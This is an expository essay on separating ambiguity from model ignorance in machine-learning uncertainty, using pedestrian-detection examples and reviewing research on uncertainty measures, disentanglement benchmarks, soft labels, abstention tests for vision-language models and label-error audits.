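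A car that has to choose between braking and driving on needs a different one. Suppose that a needless stop costs 1 unit and hitting a person costs 100. If p is the probability of a person, braking has an expected loss of 1 − p and driving on has an expected loss of 100p. Then

h(p) = min(1 − p, 100p)

At p = 0.5 the car should brake, and the expected loss is 0.5. At p = 0.01 braking is only slightly better than not braking, and the expected loss is 0.99. Entropy ranks the two cases in the opposite order, with 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. The models that give the woman in the dark coat a probability of 0.01 therefore have very low uncertainty as measured by entropy, but close to the maximum as measured by the expected loss of the braking decision.

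The measure also gives a sensible result for the man on the scooter. If hitting a pedestrian and hitting a rider incur the same loss, uncertainty about his class adds nothing to the expected loss of braking or driving on. That uncertainty would matter for a different decision, such as how much room to leave for someone who may speed up.

Bickford Smith and colleagues separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty by estimating how much new data would reduce the expected loss. This reduction depends on the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected, so anyone who uses the distinction has to specify all three. They recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount of data rather than relying on the reduction from unlimited data, which nobody ever has.

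The same approach gives the value of the second frame. It reduced the entropy of the distant shape from 1 bit to 0.60, but the car would brake whether the shape moved or stayed still, because even a 29% chance of a person is far above the threshold for braking. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 with or without the second frame. A frame sharp enough to identify every post would be worth the full 0.5, because the car could then drive past the posts without stopping.

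Bickford Smith and colleagues admit that it can be hard to know what the loss should be, and few people would agree on how many needless stops are as bad as one injury. Their proposal also takes the probability from the model. If the model gives the woman in the dark coat a probability of 0.0001, the expected loss is 0.01, and the car drives on. They conclude that a model's uncertainty alone doesn't show whether to trust the model, and that testers also need to compare its predictions with an outside source.

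### When more data can't help

Kendall and Gal give the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty: the part of uncertainty that enough data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the usual measure, the mutual information in the entropy formula.

A small example is enough for the proof. Inputs come from two regions, X = 0 and X = 1. A hidden variable J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region 0, each label is a fair coin toss independent of J. In region 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

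1. The label in region 1 equals J, which could be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.
2. Someone who knew J would know the label. The aleatoric part is therefore zero, and the measure counts the whole bit as epistemic.
3. The labels in region 0 are coin tosses whatever J is, so even a billion of them reveal nothing about it. The whole bit remains.
4. According to the definition, uncertainty that more training data can't remove isn't epistemic. It must then be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero.

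A single label from region 1 would reveal J and remove the whole bit. An obvious reply is therefore that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction, but points out that one then has to specify which data. This leads to a division into three parts:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the hidden fact.
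- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data of the kind already collected.
- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty shrinks only if the data come from somewhere else.

A poster of a person can illustrate the division, though the example isn't from Young's paper. Suppose that a training set contains no posters, and that J is the labelling policy, which either counts pictures of people as pedestrians or doesn't. The detector is then tested on a poster. Another million training images from the same poster-free streets would teach it a lot about real pedestrians but nothing about the policy. If a policy already exists and annotators always follow it, one labelled poster or the labelling guide would reveal it.

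If annotators follow the policy nine times out of ten, a detector that considers both policies equally likely matches the third row of the table, where one policy gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. It has 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Images without posters do not reduce this uncertainty, but labelled posters reduce it quickly, and by Young's bound it is below 0.01 bits after ten. The 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty remain because annotators will keep making mistakes.

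Real training sets seldom exclude a kind of example completely. Young shows that even a few examples from region 1 eventually shrink the epistemic part, but the rarer those examples are, the more data is required. If one example in 10,000 is a poster and annotators are still right nine times out of ten, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty will remain, on average, after 7,800 examples. A developer will learn more by photographing ten posters than by waiting for posters to turn up in the data.

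More data can also increase the epistemic part. Suppose that the hidden fact and the label are two independent coin tosses, and a sensor reports only whether they match. At first, the 1 bit of uncertainty about the label is aleatoric, because knowing the hidden fact wouldn't help to predict the label. Once the sensor reports, the total is still 1 bit, but it is all epistemic, because knowing the hidden fact would now reveal the label. In a simulation with smooth random functions, Young found a slight rise in epistemic uncertainty, from about 0.017 to 0.021 bits, as the sample grew from 2 points to 32.

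It is fair to object that few researchers take the definition so literally. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves ask what "reducible" means, and they describe both kinds of uncertainty as dependent on the setting. Young agrees that the general point is not new, but replies that software and tests often rely on the literal version. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, and some researchers validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. An estimate could pass that test and still be wrong about posters. (Young also proves that trained networks can stop disagreeing while the true epistemic part stays positive.)

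The theorem doesn't affect Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's version of the distinction, which already depends on what the modeller can do. But it shows that a developer shouldn't buy more of the same images just because the uncertainty is called "epistemic".

### If the car has to decide now

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that if a system is forced to make a decision, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant, a point Bayesian statisticians often make. Someone who has to bet on a coin should bet the same way whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is completely unknown, because the probability of heads is one half in both cases. Similarly, a car that must act on one frame should brake at p = 0.5 whether that probability comes from long experience of distant shapes or from almost none.

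PNNL, an American national laboratory, reports that some analysts in probabilistic risk assessment hold a similar view. They consider doubt about how to classify an uncertainty unimportant if it doesn't affect any conclusion that matters to the decision. This seems right for a single forced decision with fixed probabilities.

It is less convincing for a series of decisions. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. Suppose a test contains 100 posters, each with a 50% chance of being labelled "pedestrian", and the detector boxes none of them. If an annotator tossed a coin for each poster, the detector will have about 50 misses, and almost certainly between 35 and 65. If the 50% reflects ignorance of a policy that annotators always follow, it will have either 100 misses or none. The expected number of misses is 50 in both cases, but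 a developer who assumes independent errors would consider 0 and 100 misses practically impossible.

A system can often decline to answer, or the car can slow down while it collects more frames. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the extra data would show. Kheirandish and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether tuberculosis patients will be cured. A quick smear test often misses the bacteria, and a more reliable culture takes about eight weeks. For two of the five patients they show, adding the culture result didn't improve the prediction at any stage. The model was already right about one of them and stayed wrong about the other.

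The developer has the most options, and the right one depends on the source of uncertainty. Suppose she can buy labels for another 100,000 single images from the same streets. The labels would give a more precise estimate of how often shapes like the distant one are people, perhaps 48% instead of "about half", but wouldn't show whether this one is. They would also show more precisely how annotators split on the scooter, but wouldn't fill the gap in the guide. They would probably help with the woman in the dark coat, if the images include enough people at dusk and the annotators look carefully. They wouldn't help with posters if those streets have none. Uncertainty can be epistemic both when the detector's training data has few examples, as with pedestrians at dusk, and when it has none, as with posters, but buying these labels makes sense only for the pedestrians.

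## Whether models can tell ambiguity from their own ignorance

A developer choosing between more labels and a sharper camera would like her detector's outputs to show which would help. But the detector can give both the distant shape and the woman in the dark coat a probability of 0.5. Researchers have looked for other signals that separate the two cases. To test a signal, they first need images they know to be ambiguous.

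### More than one possible class

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input x truly ambiguous if

P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c

The definition doesn't mention any model, which is its main advantage. A classifier may give 3 and 8 equal probabilities for a clear 3, but that doesn't make the image ambiguous.

However, any nonzero probability of a second class is enough to make an image truly ambiguous. The woman in the dark coat has a one-in-a-million chance of being a wax figure, so her picture is ambiguous, along with nearly every other photograph of a person. In practice, Weiss and colleagues use a much stricter standard. For their test images, the probabilities of the two classes may differ by at most 0.25, so both lie between 0.375 and 0.625.

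The definition also assumes that every input has a distribution over classes. For the distant shape, P(person | x) is the share of such shapes that are people. If the labelling guide has no label for the man on the scooter, he has no such share, because nobody can count how many men like him are pedestrians. The share of annotators who answer "pedestrian" could substitute, but it depends on who they are and how long they look. Weiss and colleagues appeal to a hypothetical expert with perfect training, who would have no rule for the scooter either.

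They also checked how often a classifier's uncertainty indicates ambiguity. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. They inspected by hand the 300 for which an ordinary classifier's output had the highest entropy, and judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. Some of the other 282 weren't valid digits, and others were clear digits that the classifier hadn't learned to recognise. The choice of the 18 was subjective, but even a more generous judge would still find most of the 300 unambiguous.

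### How AmbiGuess makes an ambiguous digit

Because natural examples are so scarce, Weiss and colleagues built a program called AmbiGuess to generate them. It uses autoencoders, which are pairs of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in what engineers call the latent space, which here has two dimensions. AmbiGuess works as follows:

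1. Choose two classes, such as 0 and 7, and train an autoencoder on images of those two only. With all ten digits in one space, the 4s might lie between the 0s and the 7s, and a point halfway would decode to a 4.
2. During training, use a third network, the discriminator, to push the encoded images into two separate clusters, one for each class, with few points between them.
3. Discard the autoencoder if its discriminator gives the higher probability to the right class for 90% of ordinary images or fewer.
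4. Divide the region between the clusters into a grid. Ask the discriminator for the two class probabilities at the centre of each cell, and drop the cells where they are far apart.
5. Pick random points from the remaining cells and decode them into images. Favour cells where a small step changes the image a lot, so that the images vary.
6. Label each image with the discriminator's two probabilities, and keep it only if they are close enough.

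Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of digits and did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They added 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 test images to each collection.

Classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits gave the highest probability to the more likely class for 53% of the ambiguous test digits. For 95%, their two most likely classes were the two that AmbiGuess had blended. A good model should behave this way on an image that could be either digit. But for classifiers trained only on ordinary digits, the two most likely classes matched the blended pair in 32% of cases. Classifiers had to train on many blends before they could reliably identify both candidates, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle the first ambiguous image of a new kind.

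The labels also come from a network rather than people. In one failure that Weiss and colleagues show, the discriminator gave a high probability to 1 because of a barely visible line inside what most people would call a clear 0. They reviewed 300 images from each collection themselves and left a proper experiment with human judges to future work.

These images also differ from the distant shape because no further evidence could show which digit a blend of a 0 and a 7 is. Nobody wrote the blend, whereas someone who scribbles a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 knows which it is. The blend is closer to a borderline case than to an underdetermined input, so a detector that recognises such blends may or may not recognise shapes that are too far away to identify.

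### Sixteen detectors of uncertain inputs

With these images, Weiss and colleagues compared 16 methods that flag inputs on which a classifier is likely to fail. They used four kinds of difficult input: ambiguous images, corrupted images, adversarial images (altered slightly to make a classifier fail) and invalid images, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random difficult image as more uncertain than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for four of the methods, with digits first and clothes second.

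| Method | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Adversarial | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the classifier's output | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.76 | not tested | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Distance from the training images | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

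Entropy was best at finding ambiguous images and weaker on the other three kinds. The distance method, which compares the network's internal activity on an image with its activity on training images of the same class, had the opposite strengths. Its score of 0.31 means that it usually rated ambiguous digits as less unusual than ordinary ones. This follows partly from the design, since the classifiers had trained on thousands of similar blends.

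The second row shows the mutual information from the entropy formula, which should respond to ignorance but not to ambiguity. On digits, it was as good at finding ambiguous images as at finding corrupted ones.

Each score compares difficult images with ordinary ones, not ambiguous images with hard but determinate ones. Entropy separates a blend of 0 and 7 from a clean 7 very well, but it also rises for many corrupted 7s that a person could read. To tell blends from corrupted digits, a tester would have to combine methods and treat an image as ambiguous if its entropy is high and it is close to the training images.

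That combination should work for the distant shape if the detector has trained on many such shapes. It fails for the woman in the dark coat if hasty annotators labelled many similar training images, because her image then also has high entropy and is close to the training images. If the training set has hardly anyone in dark clothes, her image may be far from it even when the detector is confidently wrong, and the distance method could then help.

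Weiss and colleagues chose digits and clothes because the causes of failure are easy to tell apart in these images, and they warn that this may not be true of more complex data. Most pairs of clothing classes have no realistic ambiguity, since real objects don't fall between, say, a shoe and a bag. Weiss and colleagues note that a self-driving car could plausibly meet something that might be a pickup or an SUV, but is unlikely to meet something that might be an SUV or a bicycle. The autoencoder's score for invalid images also fell from 1.00 to 0.49 between two collections of small greyscale pictures. Its performance may not carry over to street scenes, which differ from both collections far more than the collections differ from each other.

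### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a larger test on natural photographs. They reimplemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty and compared them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). Twelve of the methods produce many predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

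The two parts ranked the images in nearly the same order. If the split worked, some images would score high on one part and low on the other. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A second formula for splitting the uncertainty did no better.

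Estimates of ambiguity and of ignorance are bound to correlate somewhat, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so models are more ignorant about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, one from an ordinary network's output and the other from a distance method, so a high correlation is not inevitable on these photographs.

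Low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates isn't enough, because two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Each estimate also has to track the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure. For aleatoric uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the estimates with the entropy of several annotators' votes, and nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed ordinary photographs with an equal number of corrupted ones and measured how well each method picked out the corrupted ones. The distance method did best, and its estimates were unrelated to annotators' disagreement, as they should be. But it had been trained on corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

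Both standards are open to doubt. Votes split over hard images as well as ambiguous ones, and corruption can remove the detail that decides the answer, making an image both underdetermined and unfamiliar. A method that perfectly distinguished ambiguity from ignorance could therefore score badly on both tasks.

The methods were much better at the simpler task of choosing which images a classifier should decline to label. Accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the classifier declines more of the uncertain ones. Almost every method achieved this about equally well, and few beat an ordinary network. An uncertainty score can therefore show fairly reliably which answers to withhold, without showing whether the uncertainty comes from the image or the model. The methods' rankings on the small images of CIFAR-10 also transferred poorly to ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine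 of the 13 tasks.

### Why training doesn't fix the split

A likely reason for the entanglement is that a score that compares only the models' average prediction with the labels can't distinguish two models that both predict 0.5 from two that predict 0 and 1. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 methods that predict numbers instead of classes. Each method was tuned separately under 312 conditions, and the paper points out that the tuning score depends only on total uncertainty, so it doesn't reward any particular split between ambiguity and ignorance.

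*JUCAL* tries to correct the balance after training. Usual calibration methods turn all of a model's uncertainty up or down together. *JUCAL* has two settings, c₁ for the uncertainty within each model and c₂ for the disagreement between models. With two classes, let z be a model's log odds for "person" and z̄ the average over the models. The adjusted log odds are

z′ = (z̄ + c₂(z − z̄)) / c₁

Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 and the other gives 0.1, so their log odds are 2.2 and −2.2. Setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2 changes the log odds to 4.4 and −4.4, or probabilities of 0.988 and 0.012, and raises the epistemic part of the uncertainty from 0.53 bits to 0.90. If both models give 0.5, their probabilities don't change, so *JUCAL* can raise the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs without changing it for the distant shape.

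In text classification experiments, *JUCAL* improved the usual measure of how well the probabilities fit the labels by up to 15%. But c₂ can only scale existing disagreement between models. If every model gives the woman in the dark coat a probability of 0.01, z equals z̄ and c₂ has no effect.

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also be useful for collecting data without accurately measuring what the model doesn't know. Developers often use such estimates to choose which examples to label next. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares choices based on the true epistemic part of a model's expected error with choices based on the model's own estimates. In one test, choosing by the true values beat random choice for all 14 methods, but for ten of them the model's own epistemic or total estimate worked even better.

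### When the system can ask a question

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, conclude from such results that two numbers are the wrong output for agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple cases. If a developer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data she collects. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't reduce it, and others call it epistemic because a better type of model could. The same disagreement applies to a detector too small to learn what people look like at dusk, and calling its uncertainty aleatoric would wrongly suggest that the picture is ambiguous.

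An agent can also ask for more information. Kirchhof and colleagues want it to recognise two sorts of gap in a request. The user may have left out a fact, such as the country when asking for a film's release date, or may not have made clear what the task is. These resemble underdetermined inputs and borderline cases. For an unclear task, they average the answer over the possible tasks t:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x)

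The terms of the sum are more useful than the total, as the man on the scooter shows. Suppose a model considers two labelling rules equally likely, one that makes him a pedestrian and one that makes him a rider. Its total probability that he is a pedestrian is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. For the distant shape, the model assigns 0.5 under each rule, so the total is also 0.5. A tester can tell the two images apart by stating each rule in turn and repeating the question, as with the two groups of annotators who get different rules.

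Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study in which the best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That model is several generations old, so the figure is no guide to current systems. Kirchhof and colleagues also warn that an agent may ask a question only because people often ask it in similar conversations, even if the user has already supplied the answer. This warning is less likely to become outdated, and it makes a clarifying question weak evidence that the agent has detected ambiguity.

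They accept that the two terms are still useful during training, for example in choosing which data to label, and that numbers work well for communication between machines. A car's path-planning software can apply a threshold to a probability more easily than it can interpret a paragraph about unclear shapes.

### Learning from the votes

A model can also learn about ambiguity directly, by training on soft labels instead of majority answers. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators have good reasons to disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct answer and not a noisy estimate of one. They measure how far a model's output q is from the votes p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

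D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c) / q(c))

The divergence between the annotators' votes and the model's probabilities is zero if the model reproduces the votes exactly. If six of ten annotators choose "person" and the model gives "person" 0.9, the divergence is 0.31. Training on the majority label rewards the model for moving that probability even further from the votes, towards 1.

Singh and colleagues took 1,103 pictures from a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 votes per picture, choosing them to cover every level of disagreement. They trained one classifier on the votes and another on the majority labels. The accuracies were almost equal, at 78.1% and 78.5%, but training on the votes reduced the divergence from 0.596 to 0.406 and raised the correlation between output entropy and vote entropy from 0.35 to 0.49. These are averages over all the pictures, so they don't show how much of the improvement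 came from pictures that people really disputed.

For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to relabel samples of MNIST and of Ambiguous-MNIST, a collection of generated digits. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it showed each of the ten digits. Annotators were unanimous on 60% of the MNIST images but only 19% of the generated ones. On a third of the generated images, the human majority chose a different digit from the one the original labels favoured.

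These generated digits are part of Dirty-MNIST, which *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls the main standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues had already objected that Dirty-MNIST's makers picked the images with the same sort of uncertainty measure that the dataset is meant to test.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on different labels for the same images. These are the results for one of them, LeNet, on the generated digits, with the new human labels as the standard:

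| Training labels | Accuracy, people agree | Accuracy, people disagree | Divergence, people agree | Divergence, people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from a network | 77.7% | 56.3% | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| Human majority | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Human soft labels | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Most of the gain in accuracy on agreed images came from correcting the labels. Replacing the original labels with the human majority added 14.8 points, and soft labels added only another 4.0. Someone who compared only the first row with the third would credit all 18.8 points to soft labels. Soft labels barely changed the divergence where people agreed, but almost halved it where they disagreed. A single average would hide this difference. In a street-scene test with these same scores, where people agreed on 95% of the objects, the overall divergence would fall only from 0.298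 to 0.273, and a tester might conclude that soft labels hardly matter.

The choice of labels to score against matters as much. On the disputed images, the network trained on the original labels scored 88% against those labels, while the network trained on human soft labels scored 59%. Against the human majority label, the first network scored 56% and the second 65%. Pavlovic and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple digits and small networks. Their images also don't include digits blocked by other objects, such as parked cars.

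### The same vote for three reasons

Suppose hasty annotators split evenly over the woman in the dark coat, the distant shape and the man on the scooter, and a detector learns to match their votes with zero divergence. It gives all three images a probability of 0.5, so its output doesn't show why people disagreed about any of them.

For the woman, the perfect match is a fault, because the detector has learned to reproduce mistakes the annotators made in haste. Singh and colleagues defend soft labels for cases where people legitimately disagree, but the votes alone aren't enough to identify those cases.

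Pavlovic and colleagues found a hint that training may provide more information than the votes alone. Among the individual digits they inspected, networks trained from different random starting points varied most on images with two reasonable readings, and less on images where one annotator had obviously slipped. This finding rests on a few examples and would need to be tested on images where the cause of the disagreement is known. A more direct approach would be to train the model to predict annotators' stated reasons as well as their votes. The model would then have a separate output for each reason, which a tester could check for accuracy.

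### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in words, so they can at least include a reason in an answer. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early large benchmark for this, with about 178,000 questions. Half the questions have a definite answer, and the right response to the rest is some form of "I don't know".

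Some of the unanswerable questions came from altered photographs. One program found the object that a question was about, another masked it, and a third filled the gap with plausible background. The question could then be answered from the original picture but not from the altered one. The process often failed, and a team member who checked about 6,000 of the test examples found roughly one in five invalid.

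Chandu and colleagues classify the altered pictures as cases of epistemic uncertainty, along with questions that require outside knowledge or are too complex. They classify questions about the future and questions with several readings as aleatoric. But if someone has erased a car from a picture, no amount of training would enable a model to determine the car's colour. That uncertainty is aleatoric in the terms used for classifiers, so a high "epistemic" score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a model recognises its own ignorance.

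In 2024, GPT-4V scored about 72% on a sample of 500 questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, scored 47% on the full test. Further training on the benchmark's examples raised Qwen-VL-Chat's score from 64% to 79%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of early results.

Later research has focused on whether such tests measure what they are meant to measure. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) objects that many benchmarks list "unanswerable" among the options, which tests whether a model can judge a question when prompted to, not whether it would decline unprompted. The paper therefore measures the gap between the two. It also reports that in one benchmark of questions about tables, a simple program identified the unanswerable examples from the image alone with over 99% accuracy, because it only had to find the cells that the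 benchmark's makers had blanked out.

Pairing the questions guards against another shortcut, declining every question. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a benchmark, MM-UPD, that gives credit only if a model correctly answers the solvable version of a question and declines the unsolvable one. A model that always declines would score zero, despite being right on every unsolvable question. One that is right on 80% of each kind could score anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same pairs. In some of the unsolvable versions, the picture is clear but the right answer is missing from the list, as with a labelling guide that has no class for the man on the scooter. In others, the question doesn't fit the picture.

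Even a correct answer may not depend on the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 questions about images to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, after removing the images. At least one of the five was right on 2,190 questions, or 46%. Guessing could explain this, because five independent guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 76% of the time. The paper treats the result as exploratory, partly because GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and for 38% even with them. An empty reply doesn't show that the model judged the question unanswerable. Still, if a model can answer correctly without a picture, its accuracy on pictures that hide the deciding fact may also come from guessing.

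*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) comes closest to testing the distinction between hard and ambiguous images. It asks eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, where objects are. Each scene appears with the object in clear view, partly hidden and completely hidden, and "cannot determine" is correct only when the view doesn't settle the question. A model that declines to answer whenever something is in the way will lose marks on the partly hidden objects. In other questions, the flat image suggests one arrangement but the physical scene has another, and the scoring records whether the model follows the image, follows the scene or declines to answer. The test also asks which other viewpoint would settle the question.

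That last question requires more than a confidence level, and a tester could extend it to street scenes. For each image, the model would either answer or request one thing, either another frame or a rule. The tester would then supply it and check whether the model answered correctly. It would be sensible to request the next frame for the distant shape and a rule for the man on the scooter. For the woman in the dark coat, the model should answer "pedestrian". If it requests another frame, it has failed, because a careful person can already see her in the picture.

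## How ambiguous cases distort failure counts

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 labelled pedestrians. For 950 of them, a careful observer can confirm the label from the image. The other 50 are ambiguous, mostly distant shapes that a majority of annotators guessed were people. Two detectors take the test:

| Detector | Misses, 950 determinate cases | Misses, 50 ambiguous cases | Miss rate, all cases | Miss rate, determinate cases |
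|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 3.0% | 1.05% |
| B | 22 | 3 | 2.5% | 2.32% |

A developer who compares overall rates will choose B, although B misses more than twice as many people whom a careful observer can see. The ambiguous cases make up 5% of the test but two thirds of A's misses, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

B boxes 47 of the 50 ambiguous shapes and A boxes 30, but B's higher count isn't necessarily a strength. B finds 17 more people than A if all the shapes are people, and raises 17 more false alarms if they are all posts. The images don't show which is closer to the truth, so these 50 cases mainly measure how readily each detector outputs "pedestrian" when the image is ambiguous. That tendency matters for the braking software, but it differs from the ability to find people who are visible, and the overall miss rate mixes the two.

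### Removing misses after the test

Separating the ambiguous cases creates an opportunity for abuse. Suppose A's developer looks through its ten determinate misses and decides that eight of them were ambiguous. That leaves two misses among 942 determinate cases, so the miss rate falls by about four fifths, to about 0.21%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

The developer may be sincere. Someone who knows that the detector missed a woman in a dark coat will look for what made the picture difficult, and can easily take the poor light as proof that nobody could have seen her. They have no reason to look as closely at the pedestrians A found.

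Excluding a miss as ambiguous also changes the rate far more than excluding a detection. Removing one of A's ten misses lowers its determinate miss rate by about a tenth, while removing one of the 940 pedestrians it found raises the rate by about a thousandth. Excusing a few misses too generously can therefore affect the rate more than hundreds of careful decisions about detections.

A developer who refuses to review any failures will keep counting labeling errors as detector failures, and there can be many labeling errors.

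### 676 apparent mistakes on ImageNet

In the best-known review of this kind, *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every apparent mistake that a large image classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers had listed several acceptable labels for many of these photographs, because about a fifth have more than one. The classifier gave an answer outside the listed labels 676 times.

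A panel of five reviewers examined 676 of the classifier's answers. No earlier panel had considered 221 of these, so all five reviewers judged each one, discussed any they disagreed on, and took the majority view, or "unclear" if the vote was tied. They then re-examined the remaining answers, including those the earlier panel had rejected. They set aside 298 of the 676 answers and kept 378 as mistakes. They rated 40.7% of the 378 as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In one major mistake, the classifier mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. A typical minor mistake confused two dog breeds, the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees.

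The count of 298 out of 676 pictures combines correct predictions, unclear cases and faulty labels, so it does not measure how many pictures were ambiguous. One photograph was labelled "tape player" and the classifier answered "cassette", which the panel accepted as another correct label. Another was labelled "bee" but showed a bee-fly, so the classifier's answer, "fly", exposed a label error. The unbaked bagel of the title, labelled "dough", is closer to a borderline case. The paper gives no breakdown of the 298, but it gives one for a second classifier. Of 198 new answers from that classifier, the panel judged 82 correct and described another ten as problematic. If the 298 had a similar mix, only a small share of them were ambiguous.

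A reviewer could easily mistake a hard image for an ambiguous one, as one of the panel's decisions shows. The classifier had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though the car had no other obvious sign of being one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of its taxis, which were the same model and had the same licence plate design. The photograph contained enough evidence for someone who knew the city's taxis, but a hurried reviewer would probably have marked it as unclear.

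After the review, the classifier's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. The review was much more likely to raise this figure than to lower it, because the panel looked only at pictures on which the classifier and the labels disagreed. If a label was wrong and the classifier gave the same wrong answer, the panel never saw the picture. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The classifier is now several generations old, so its error count is only of historical interest. Such reviews are still needed, as Guo's 2026 findings on wrong labels show. Vasudevan and colleagues also tried to make future reviews less necessary by choosing 68 photographs on which several strong classifiers had made major mistakes and listing every acceptable label they could think of. The best of the other classifiers they tried was right on 42 of the 68. Even on this small set, four newer classifiers produced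 five answers that nobody had reviewed, one of which was correct.

### Small objects and doubtful objects

In object detection, the most common label error is a missing box. Penquitt and colleagues counted such errors in their 2026 relabelling of KITTI, Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. For most of the images, three annotators in turn marked everything that might belong to a class, and two more drew or corrected the boxes. At least 11 annotators then chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve", which gave every object a soft label. An object counted as missing if it had little or no overlap with every original box (an intersection over union of at most 0.1).

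The headline counts use two sets of criteria. The looser set includes objects of any size whose soft label gives the class a share of at least 0.5. The stricter set requires a share of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels. Under the stricter set, the number of missing labels falls from 16,219 to 2,685 on COCO and from 22,710 to 961 on KITTI.

A reader might infer that most of the missing objects were ambiguous. But the stricter criteria change agreement and size together, so the fall can't be put down to ambiguity alone. The appendix gives enough figures to separate the two (those for KITTI add up its training and validation images):

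| Minimum share of votes | Minimum height | Missing labels, COCO | Missing labels, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 16,219 | 22,710 |
| 0.8 | none | 11,855 | 13,105 |
| 0.5 | 40 pixels | 3,182 | 1,179 |
| 0.8 | 40 pixels | 2,685 | 961 |

Requiring more agreement removes 27% of the missing labels on COCO and 42% on KITTI, while requiring a height of at least 40 pixels removes 80% and 95%. Small objects aren't always doubtful. On COCO, 70% of the missing objects below 40 pixels still had a share of at least 0.8, so most annotators thought they could recognise them.

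Agreement is weaker evidence for some classes than for others, because annotators saw a suggested class before they answered and it influenced some classes more than others. To measure the effect, Penquitt and colleagues had other annotators classify a sample without a suggestion. For COCO's kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the average share of the suggested class from 73% to 90%. A statistical correction removed a little over half of that increase. For people in COCO, the suggestion made almost no difference, so a share of 0.8 is stronger evidence for a person than for a kitchen object.

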